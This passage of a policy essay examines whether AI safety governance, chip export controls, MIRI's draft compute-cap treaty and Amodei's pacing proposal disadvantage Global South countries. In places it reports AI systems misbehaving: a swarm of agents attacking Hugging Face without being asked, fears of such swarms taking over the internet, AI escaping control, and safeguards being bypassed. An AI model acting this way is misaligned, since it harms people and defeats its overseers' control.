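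Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe what can go wrong after deployment. Their foundation, Eticas, audited a Latin American government's model for ranking children by risk, which held data on 3.9 million children. Officials meant it to find children whose rights were in danger, but it predicted whether the state would separate a child from the family, because that was the outcome the developers could predict best. Children the agency had never noticed were therefore likely to remain unnoticed.

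The model's headline score was 0.94, on a scale where 1 means it ranks every child correctly and 0.5 is no better than chance. But only about 3 in 1,000 children were separated from their families, so most of that score came from recognising children who were never likely to be separated. At the threshold in use, the model caught 73% of the separated children. If those rates held for all 3.9 million children, it would miss about 3,200 of the 11,700 who were separated. It would also flag about 195,000 children, the top 5%, more than nine in ten of whom would not be separated. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and nobody published it.

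No test for bioweapons or loss of control would have found these faults. Researchers have listed 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed AI in the whole Global South over ten years. They argue that the safety institutes will not close this gap because their mandates cover only frontier models and leave out systems already in use. Eticas carries out audits and so would benefit from more of them, but *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, also found few tools for handling real-world AI incidents at scale.

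Their claim about the institutes is somewhat too sweeping. In 2025 the network ran a joint exercise that tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. They also present the International AI Safety Report as the network's first output, but governments commissioned it at Bletchley, a year before the network first met. Experts from 33 countries worked on the 2025 edition.

The two kinds of harm in this dispute call for different remedies. Poor coverage of languages is a flaw in frontier testing by its own standards, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers rarely tested. The institutes could correct this without changing their purpose. A welfare algorithm that misranks children needs an auditor with access to government records, which a foreign laboratory would not have and probably should not. Galdon Clavell and Magaard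 themselves want development banks and foundations to make independent audits a condition of their grants and loans.

Southern governments also bear some responsibility. Brazil's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, but less than 0.5 percent of that, at most $21 million, is for governance and oversight. This is about twice the average budget of one safety institute. In Buenos Aires, the law allowed city police to run facial-recognition searches only on people on a list of fugitives, but they ran searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on it. Local civil-society groups challenged the system in court, and the judges declared it unconstitutional.

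How "safety" is defined determines which problems get international staff and money. According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists different risks from the institutes'. It covers environmental damage, bias and failures of data protection, unemployment and unequal access, and threats to African values such as disinformation and the loss of local knowledge. A government that works from this list may reasonably ask why a summit on "AI safety" barely addresses most of it.

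### The case for small groups

Small groups of countries can usually start sooner than the UN. The American and British institutes signed a partnership in April 2024, five months after Bletchley, and promised to run joint adversarial tests on models and share their test data. According to the ITU, Britain later made agreements with Singapore and Canada. At the UN, Guterres formed his advisory body in October 2023, but the General Assembly did not agree to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue until August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that international rule-making takes years, while AI systems change within months or even weeks.

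The comparison makes small groups look slightly better than they are, because two laboratories that agree to work together have a far easier task than 193 governments creating an institution. Small groups also depend heavily on each member's politics. For example, within fifteen months of the Bletchley summit, the United States and Britain had both refused to sign the Paris declaration. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh still prefer a system centred on the UN because, they argue, a gap in one country's rules can endanger all the others.

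A stronger argument rests on the nature of catastrophic risks. Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen requires people who know how to make one. The test questions and answers may be dangerous to publish, and the testers may need access to a company's unreleased model. Few governments can meet these conditions, and involving untrained delegates in the testing would not make anyone safer.

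This justifies having only a few testers, but not letting the same countries decide alone which dangers to test for, what result is too dangerous, or who may see the findings. A health ministry in Malawi could learn that a model on sale in its country had failed a bioweapons test without running the test itself. If the institutes withheld the hazardous details but shared their conclusions, they would keep most of the benefit of specialisation and answer part of the criticism.

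### The UN alternative, and seats without staff

The UN responded by opening the political discussion to every state and giving the scientific work to individual experts. Its advisory body wanted a panel of independent scientists to report every year on what AI can do and what risks it poses, and an intergovernmental dialogue to discuss the findings. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) describes the two bodies as a move towards a more inclusive system. Guterres said that 111 states at the first Global Dialogue were new to AI talks, close to the 118 that had been outside the earlier initiatives. If that count is accurate, it would nearly settle the complaint about attendance.

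It did much less to settle who sets the agenda. Orembo reports that the Geneva safety session was about interoperability, or making national rules compatible, which presupposed that governments already agreed on what safety is. A delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies writes the standards, and a South African speaker demanded rules that reflect developing countries' circumstances. Costa Rica's science minister added that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks. This last point is perhaps the most useful of the three, because it explains how an agenda can be narrow without anyone meaning to exclude others, since researchers study the failures they can observe.

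Chatham House describes a deadlock that changing who participates would not break. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has little reason to accept international limits on them. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Even if the other 191 governments fully agreed on an agenda, they would have no way to apply it to the most important firms.

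The scientific panel's 40 members come from 40 countries and every UN region, and nearly half are women. *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay in Envoy by a former IAEA insider, argues that this diversity is partly superficial. It estimates that more than two-thirds of the members originate in the Global North or hold a second, Northern nationality, and says that most studied at elite universities in North America and Europe. The essay does not explain how it counted members, and its approach would unfairly group a scientist who was born and raised in Lagos and later took a British passport with those from the North.

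The author's experience at the IAEA is more persuasive. Officials from developing countries held senior posts there, but their home countries often had too few trained scientists to use what the agency offered or to challenge its technical advice. Small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent from the General Assembly's vote on the AI panel. The essay interprets their absence as quiet dissatisfaction, but a similar lack of capacity may equally explain it, since a mission with a handful of diplomats cannot follow every vote. That explanation would better support the author's main argument.

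A government in that position needs people who can read a test result, ask what the testers left out and run a different test. It gains little from one more seat. Okolo and Raji propose policy research centres at local universities, fellowships for officials and regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. Orembo doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could support an institute and suggests a single one under the African Union, with civil-society groups reporting the harms they see. The institute's staff could test imported models in African languages and bring their own evidence to the UN panel. Kenya has made a start by joining the institutes' network and opening a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new AI applications under official supervision.

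## Do controls on chips and models hold back latecomers?

American companies design nearly all of the best AI chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted their export, mainly to stay ahead of China. Some safety researchers want compute controls to stop anyone, including Americans, from training a model that people could not control.

A control's exemptions usually show its purpose. A government that wants to win a rivalry leaves its own companies free to build, whereas one that wants to prevent accidents or misuse has to restrict the leading companies first, because they are the most likely to build something dangerous.

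### American export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, responded with the H800, a modified chip whose slower links to other chips kept it within the limits. A year later the department extended the licence requirement to chips like the H800 and to other countries through which chips might reach China. By 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), as well as companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

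A week before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy American chips without limit. Export Compliance Daily lists them as ten members of the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. None belongs to the Global South, but the list also left out 17 of the EU's 27 members. Countries under arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, could expect to be refused. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore, fell into a middle group.

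Each country in the middle group would have had an allocation of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, through 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, would normally have approved licences up to that number and refused them afterwards. Small orders would have needed no licence and would not have counted towards the allocation. Under this exemption, each buyer could have imported up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) a year. TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. One H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the limit came to 1,700 chips, and ten universities in one country could have imported 17,000 between them each year.

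Large, trusted companies had another route. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), an approved American or allied company could build data centres almost anywhere if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with a million such chips could have put 70,000 of them in Brazil, more than Brazil's whole ordinary allocation. A Brazilian company could have applied for a separate status, subject to American security conditions. TecEx, a company that handles technology shipments, puts the limit under that status at 320,000 chips over two years. A country in the middle group could therefore have hosted a great deal of compute if the United States approved the owner.

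BIS justified the rule on familiar safety grounds, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. But in the same announcement Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". Critics can cite this as a plain statement of gatekeeping. The rule also set no limit on what American companies could train at home. It controlled exports of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. That exemption makes much more sense if the aim is to keep valuable secrets from rivals than if it is to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

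The Diffusion Rule never stopped a shipment. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement (WilmerHale, *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused*, 2025). BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected mainly that the rule would have harmed American industry. American officials also complained that it would have relegated dozens of countries to a second tier, as those countries had been saying themselves.

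### The rules in force now

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took eighteen months. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally abolished the rule and its three groups. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence to be shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

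In the five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption has a rationale, because American authorities can more easily punish an American company that diverts chips. But it also means that the quickest way for Brazil to get more compute is to let an American company own it.

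BIS considers each application individually, weighing how well the destination country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with American enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Countries that tolerate evasion may face restrictions on their exports to the United States. A government that wants a reliable supply of chips therefore has good reason to adopt an export policy that satisfies Washington. Days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Foreign governments and companies could comment on the American rule for 60 days, starting on the day it took effect.

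The rule also covers rented compute. Chinese companies had found that they could use data centres in other countries to rent chips they were not allowed to buy. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to companies from arms-embargoed countries. Some of the 22 embargoed countries have no part in the rivalry over AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and Haiti are included because of armed conflict.

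The Congolese foreign minister had complained at the Security Council two months earlier about rules made without developing countries. This rule does not affect Congolese companies for now, because none is likely to need 750 H100s, which would cost about $13 million a year to rent at $2 per chip-hour. But suppliers would be suspicious of a future AI company in Kinshasa because of a war it did not start.

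A latecomer that designs its own chips still faces these rules, because the factories that make advanced chips depend on American technology and have to follow American rules too. These factories now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips if the designer is not on an approved or authorised list. Holland & Knight point out that designers based outside two groups of favoured countries and Taiwan cannot be "authorised", which immediately affects Israeli companies. A start-up in Nairobi could not be authorised either.

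Judging by their exemptions, the controls on chips and models serve a rivalry. They may also keep chips from some dangerous users, but they do not limit what OpenAI or Google are allowed to train in the United States.

### A ceiling for every country

The best-developed plan for safety controls is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The plan has fifteen articles with commentary and proposes specific limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

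Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, and either could refuse. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many chips would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, even if they ran quickly and without a break.

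These limits would apply to American companies too, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. They include latecomers because they expect a partial halt to fail. They think that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped as well, somebody else would catch up within a few years.

The draft has no article on poorer states, but several of its general terms would help them:

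- Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, which is a better position than Brazil or Indonesia has now.
- Only members of the Executive Council would pay the regular budget, so a country like Malawi would owe nothing.
- Research on particular uses such as medicine and climate modelling would stay legal, and officials could allow larger training runs for some of it.
- Before the full agreement, governments might pool resources so that countries could benefit from AI without building their own, although Scher and colleagues do not say who would contribute or how much.

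Other terms would give the United States and China nearly all the power. They would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which could admit others if both agreed. Only the Council could amend the agreement, and it could ignore other members' recommendations. Surprise inspections would need consensus in the Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own soil, but a country outside the Council, such as Indonesia, could not. Sales of chipmaking equipment would also need consent from both the United States and China. A country that left the agreement would have to hand over or disable its large clusters.

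As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb a data centre if it had credible evidence of forbidden work there, even if the host country had not signed. The Council would review the attack, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself. Both also have nuclear weapons, which would make anyone hesitate to bomb their data centres, while most poorer states have no comparable protection.

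Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement will work without the two leading AI powers and that a small council can react quickly. Those are good reasons to require American and Chinese consent before anyone relaxes a limit, but they don't justify denying other members a vote on inspections, attacks or amendments that affect them.

The ceiling would also favour the leaders. By mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The draft would let people continue to use them, so American and Chinese companies would keep models that nobody else could legally match.

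Latecomers could not make up for this with cleverer methods either. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that greatly reduces the computing power needed for general-purpose models, and the design of more efficient AI chips. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, home computers could eventually train dangerous models, and inspectors could not keep up. If the danger is as great as they think, the ban is justified, but it would forbid the research most useful to a country with few chips.

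### What 1,700 chips can do

The Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption makes a useful test case, because 1,700 H100s is about as many as a well-funded latecomer might buy. At the numerical precision commonly used for training, one H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of the maximum is a realistic average. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is

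1,700 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

The table shows how long the same 1,700 chips would take to reach some other totals.

| Training run or limit | Operations | Time on 1,700 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: inspectors must approve above this | 10²² | 4 hours |
| MIRI draft: ban above this | 10²⁴ | 17 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model | 3 × 10²⁴ | 52 days |
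| GPT-4, as estimated by Epoch AI | 2 × 10²⁵ | 11 months |
| Diffusion Rule: export control on closed models | 10²⁶ | almost 5 years |

A buyer that never applied for a licence could have done about a quarter of GPT-4's training computation in 90 days, which is also as much as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in 2025. A country that used its full allocation of 50,000 chips for a single 90-day run could have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times GPT-4's total.

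In 2025 India's government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a large model for Indian languages and promised it about 4,000 H100s for six months. At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, slightly more than GPT-4 needed. They would have used only 8% of India's allocation under the Diffusion Rule, but under the MIRI draft Sarvam would have had to stop training after about a week.

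For most latecomers, the draft safety treaty would therefore be far stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which was designed to preserve American leadership. The rule would have let India build a fairly large model while American companies built much larger ones. The treaty would hold India to a lower limit, but it would also stop American companies from building anything new above that limit. Which is worse for India depends on whether it cares more about how much it may build or how far behind it is, and on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

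The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022. If methods have improved threefold each year, a skilled team could have matched it in 2026 with about an eightieth of the computation, or four days on 1,700 chips. That estimate covers only the final run, and developers use many more chips for experiments and failed attempts.

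DeepSeek is the best evidence of what a latecomer can achieve under chip controls. It trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made to comply with the first American controls. That number of chips is only slightly more than the small-order exemption would have allowed any buyer in India or Kenya. But DeepSeek also had other chips, a rich parent company and a large team of experienced engineers, and most latecomers have none of these.

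### When someone else can switch off the model

Most countries will use models trained by foreign companies, and those companies or their governments can withdraw access. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

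The order had a safety purpose, unlike most of the chip rules. If people can bypass a dangerous model's safeguards, suspending access until the company fixes the problem is sensible. But nationality is a poor measure of danger, because an American can exploit the same flaw as a Kenyan. It was also unclear what evidence the government had and how anyone could ask for a review. Foreign users could not vote for or against the government that cut them off, and they had no treaty under which to complain.

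Americans lost access this time only because Anthropic had no system for telling them apart from foreigners. If AI companies build one, the next order could affect foreigners alone. That would be less disruptive in the United States, and so probably easier for a government to repeat.

The companies themselves restrict access to their strongest tools for cyber-defence, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker as much as a defender. OpenAI, through Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, verify users' identities, monitor what they do and can expel them. Each company sets its own criteria and decides which foreign organisations to admit. A central bank in Nairobi or Dhaka has no right to be admitted and no independent body to appeal to if a company refuses.

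Some restriction is justified, since giving such tools to every applicant would arm criminals. But verification may favour organisations that American companies already know. An applicant may have to prove its staff's nationality, employer and professional credentials, which is easier for a large bank in London than for a small hospital in a country with poor public records. Biometric Update also describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia. Developers would confidentially notify a regulator about models with serious cyber capabilities, assess the risks and give different users different levels of access. A regulator could apply such a system without judging users by nationality, but poorer states would still need to know that it would consider their applications fairly.

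### Money, electricity and skills

A control holds a country back only if the country could do more without it. This is clearly true of China, whose companies have the money and engineers to use far more advanced chips than they can legally buy, but not of most low-income countries.

At 2025 prices, an H100 cost about $31,000, so 1,700 of them would cost about $53 million, excluding the building and staff. An allocation of 50,000 would cost about $1.6 billion, more than a third of what Brazil plans to spend on AI up to 2028. Few other Southern governments could have come near the limit. *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026), published by the Center for Global Development, stresses that public debt is already high across much of the developing world and leaves little room for expensive AI policies. Grigorian sees more promise in better governance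 and conditions that help businesses use existing AI.

A country can train a model on rented chips. Running 1,700 H100s for 90 days takes about 3.7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed when it published the cost of its own run, that would be about $7 million. A company in Kenya or Ghana can rent this much from an American data centre without an export licence. A government or a large bank could afford it, so the absence of such runs suggests that something other than chip controls is preventing them.

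Electricity is a problem mainly for countries that want the machines within their borders. With servers and cooling, 1,700 H100s need about 2.4 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, ninety days of power would cost about half a million dollars, which is very little compared with the price of the chips. Reliable power is harder to secure, and a blackout stops the run, forcing the developer to restart from the last saved copy. Larger sites also strain small grids. Fifty thousand chips would need about 70 megawatts, which is roughly 3% of Kenya's peak demand but a far larger share of the supply in Malawi, which can generate only a few hundred megawatts.

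Skilled people may be the scarcest resource. Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors on DeepSeek's V3 report, and 177 and 168 on the reports for two other leading Chinese models. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant compute budget. A middle-income country could train 200 good engineers, but would then have to keep them when American companies can pay many times as much.

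The constraints also affect one another. Engineers learn to train large models by training them, so a country without chips will lose the people who would know how to use the chips. Investors may avoid a data centre in Jakarta if they cannot tell whether BIS will license its next shipment. American export policy towards most of the world changed three times in less than two years, which makes it difficult to plan a data centre meant to last twenty years. Controls can therefore do harm even where lack of money is the main constraint today, and they will matter more as poorer countries become richer.

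Existing controls probably hold back a fairly small group of latecomers with money and ambitious plans, such as Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Gulf states. These countries have good reason to complain about the licences and the exemption for American owners. Removing every chip control would do little for Malawi, because it would still lack the money, electricity and engineers. A treaty like MIRI's would reach further, since its ceiling would apply even to a company in Malawi that rented chips abroad.

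### Open-weight models as an alternative

Latecomers do not need to train a large model if they can download one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is roughly right, a country that is years away from training a frontier model can still use something close to it, and neither Anthropic nor the US government can switch off a copy that runs on local machines.

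A university or a ministry can afford the hardware. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so the model fits on a cluster that costs about $500,000 and that even the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Adapting a model to a local language does not require much computation either. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of Kiswahili would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations. That is below the draft's threshold for inspectors, and the same 16 chips could do it in about two weeks.

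Free open-weight models remove much of the harm that chip controls might otherwise do to most ordinary work in schools, clinics and offices. This protection is insecure because it depends on companies continuing to give their models away. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, the main target of the November rule on rented compute. If the rule succeeds, those companies will have fewer chips for training and may release weaker models, or release them later. An American control on China could therefore also limit the free models available to a university in Dakar.

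Under the general halt in the MIRI draft, people could keep every open-weight model they had already downloaded, but nobody could train a better one above the ceiling. Closed models would stop improving too, so open ones would stay about four months of progress behind them for as long as the halt lasted. Leading companies could close the gap by publishing their models or guaranteeing access to them, but the draft requires neither.

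Publishing them would create the danger that many safety researchers fear most, because a company cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. A poor country with weak cyber-defences might gain a free assistant for its clinics but also face criminals who had downloaded the same model. The four-month delay matters little to a hospital that wants a better model to summarise patient records, but much more to a bank whose attackers already have that model.

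## Do governments of the Global South oppose slowing AI?

Few governments in the Global South have said whether they support or oppose slowing frontier AI. Most have asked for something else, usually access to the technology or a part in writing the rules. Their statements at the UN in September 2026 are useful evidence because the head of a frontier company had called for a slowdown earlier that month, with a condition that critics of gatekeeping were very likely to notice.

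### A slowdown that keeps the leader ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI down. First, AI had begun to help build its successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two before models became that dangerous would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

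Companies would keep training models under Amodei's plan, but they would take longer to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Amodei wanted governments to require this of its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and a limit on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

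Amodei's condition for this last step is that any global decision on pacing should be made "in such a way that protects the lead of the US and its allies", especially in the near term. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* quotes his sentence alongside more hopeful statements about AI that leaders of developing countries were making at the same time.

Amodei's reasons were about China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his argument that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies were "carefully preventing". If the Chinese projects avoided those risks, he argued, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, so American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wanted the democracies' lead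 to be "as large as possible" so that they could slow down more. He asked Washington to withhold advanced chips from China, pursue smugglers and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one.

America's lead over China in AI may be smaller than the plan needs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. It estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if China could not distil American companies' models, reuse their proven methods or steal their secrets. On these figures, American companies could slow down by a full year on their own and stay ahead only if China also lost much of what it learns from them.

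### Why the condition matters to critics

Most arguments for safety coordination leave open who will be ahead when it ends. But Amodei, one of its main advocates, has made preserving the existing order a condition, at least for the near term. Critics therefore no longer have to infer from exemptions and voting rules that a safety proposal would preserve that order.

It is also unclear which countries count as allies. The Biden administration listed 18 for its Diffusion Rule, none of them in the Global South. Amodei may have a longer list in mind, but the governments of countries such as Indonesia and Kenya have good reason to ask whether they are on it. Measures aimed at China also affect other countries. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to countries including Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington suspects that buyers there will pass them on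 to China. Stricter enforcement would probably make these countries' position worse.

The best defence of the condition is that if a careless developer takes the lead whenever a careful one slows down, slowing down makes everyone less safe, including people in countries with no AI companies. Amodei was also asking his own company to accept inspectors and his industry to accept limits on how fast it develops AI, neither of which holds back a start-up in Lagos. He probably had American politics in mind too, since no American government would agree to a plan that put China ahead. President Trump rejected the slowdown even with the condition attached.

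But this defence holds only if American developers are the careful ones. The incident that persuaded Amodei involved an American company, and he acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Chinese companies may well be worse, but these events do not show it. Bauschard adds that Amodei expects AI to become hard for anyone to control, yet assumes that in China it will remain a weapon the state can control. If the systems are that hard to control, an American lead offers much less protection than the condition implies.

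The condition could also make an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express applies a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure each player is that there is a prize to win. In one of the model's four cases, the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to overtake it. The sprint ends if the player behind becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not if it has fewer chips. The newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

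Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that makes it permanently second, and recommends that the United States threaten to throttle China to get a mutual one. The first Chinese reactions fit his prediction. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the essay an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". China has its own reasons to say so, but the complaint resembles what many Southern governments say about rules made without them.

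Other writers argue that the United States can slow down without much danger to its position. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months of research. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies release new models later, the Chinese companies that follow closely behind them will have less to follow and will slow down too.

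This effect would extend to latecomers elsewhere. A Kenyan developer who adapts a Chinese open-weight model would receive improvements later if both the Chinese company and the leader it follows slowed down. The developer's rank would not change. Some governments would consider the delay a small sacrifice for a safer technology. Others will notice that the test of pacing in both studies is whether it leaves the United States in front.

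The historical precedent Amodei cites is more favourable to latecomers than the condition he sets. According to the New Indian Express, he compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles. SALT bound only those two countries. A similar speed limit would let every other country catch up, though none of them would take part in the talks. The newspaper objects that such a limit would be hard to verify, because satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions.

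*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation from a follow-up essay published around the beginning of December: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development, and pacing in general. An American law based on these principles would slow American companies without imposing limits on Kenya or India. This would address the fear of gatekeeping better than many treaties could, but foreigners would have no say in the law.

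### What governments told the UN

Pakistan came closest to answering Amodei directly. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI. He then warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning a way for a few countries or companies to control access.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects this statement and others from the same week. The table sorts eight Southern governments by whether they supported restraint on frontier AI and on what terms. The entry for South Africa also draws on a speech President Cyril Ramaphosa gave earlier that month.

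| Government | Restraint at the frontier? | Condition or main request |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Takes pacing seriously | It must not let a few states or companies control access |
| South Africa | Supports outside checks on AI companies; no stated view on speed | An African stake in the rules, and more processing of minerals in Africa |
| Barbados | Supports common rules; no stated view on speed | Every state must have the chance to shape them |
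| DR Congo | Supports the UN process; no stated view on speed | A fund to build capacity, and recognition of its minerals |
| Bangladesh | No stated view | Technology transfer, training and affordable access |
| India | No stated view | Each nation's right to develop its own models |
| Nigeria | Sceptical of a policy led by fear | Freedom to use AI for health, farming and growth |
| Argentina | Opposed to early regulation | Limited liability and tax incentives for AI companies |

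Only Argentina is plainly against restraint. Its president, Javier Milei, said that government control over AI innovation would give some people the power to limit what everyone else could create. Like Dar, he objects to gatekeeping, but he has only the state in mind, whereas Dar was also worried about companies. Milei's solution is to leave companies alone, which would not help a government that fears depending on them.

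Nigeria's statement is easy to misread as opposition to slowing AI. Vice President Kashim Shettima, speaking for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." But he also acknowledged that people could use AI "to wage war", and he did not say that Anthropic or OpenAI should build their next models as fast as they can. Nigeria could use existing AI in its schools and clinics while the frontier companies slowed down, and it had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most capable models.

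Shettima would still have a reason to dislike a delay. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay will mean more deaths, many of them in countries like Nigeria. But new treatments also tend to reach poor countries late. Combination therapy for HIV transformed care in rich countries from 1996, and ten years later most Africans who needed it still did not have it. A Nigerian health minister might gain more from cheaper and quicker distribution of treatments than from faster AI progress.

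India claimed "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, added that AI would be part of India's partnership with the Global South. Whether that right conflicts with slowing AI depends on where the limit is set. Slowing only the few most advanced companies would not affect India's developers for years. The much lower limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would stop Sarvam's model for Indian languages.

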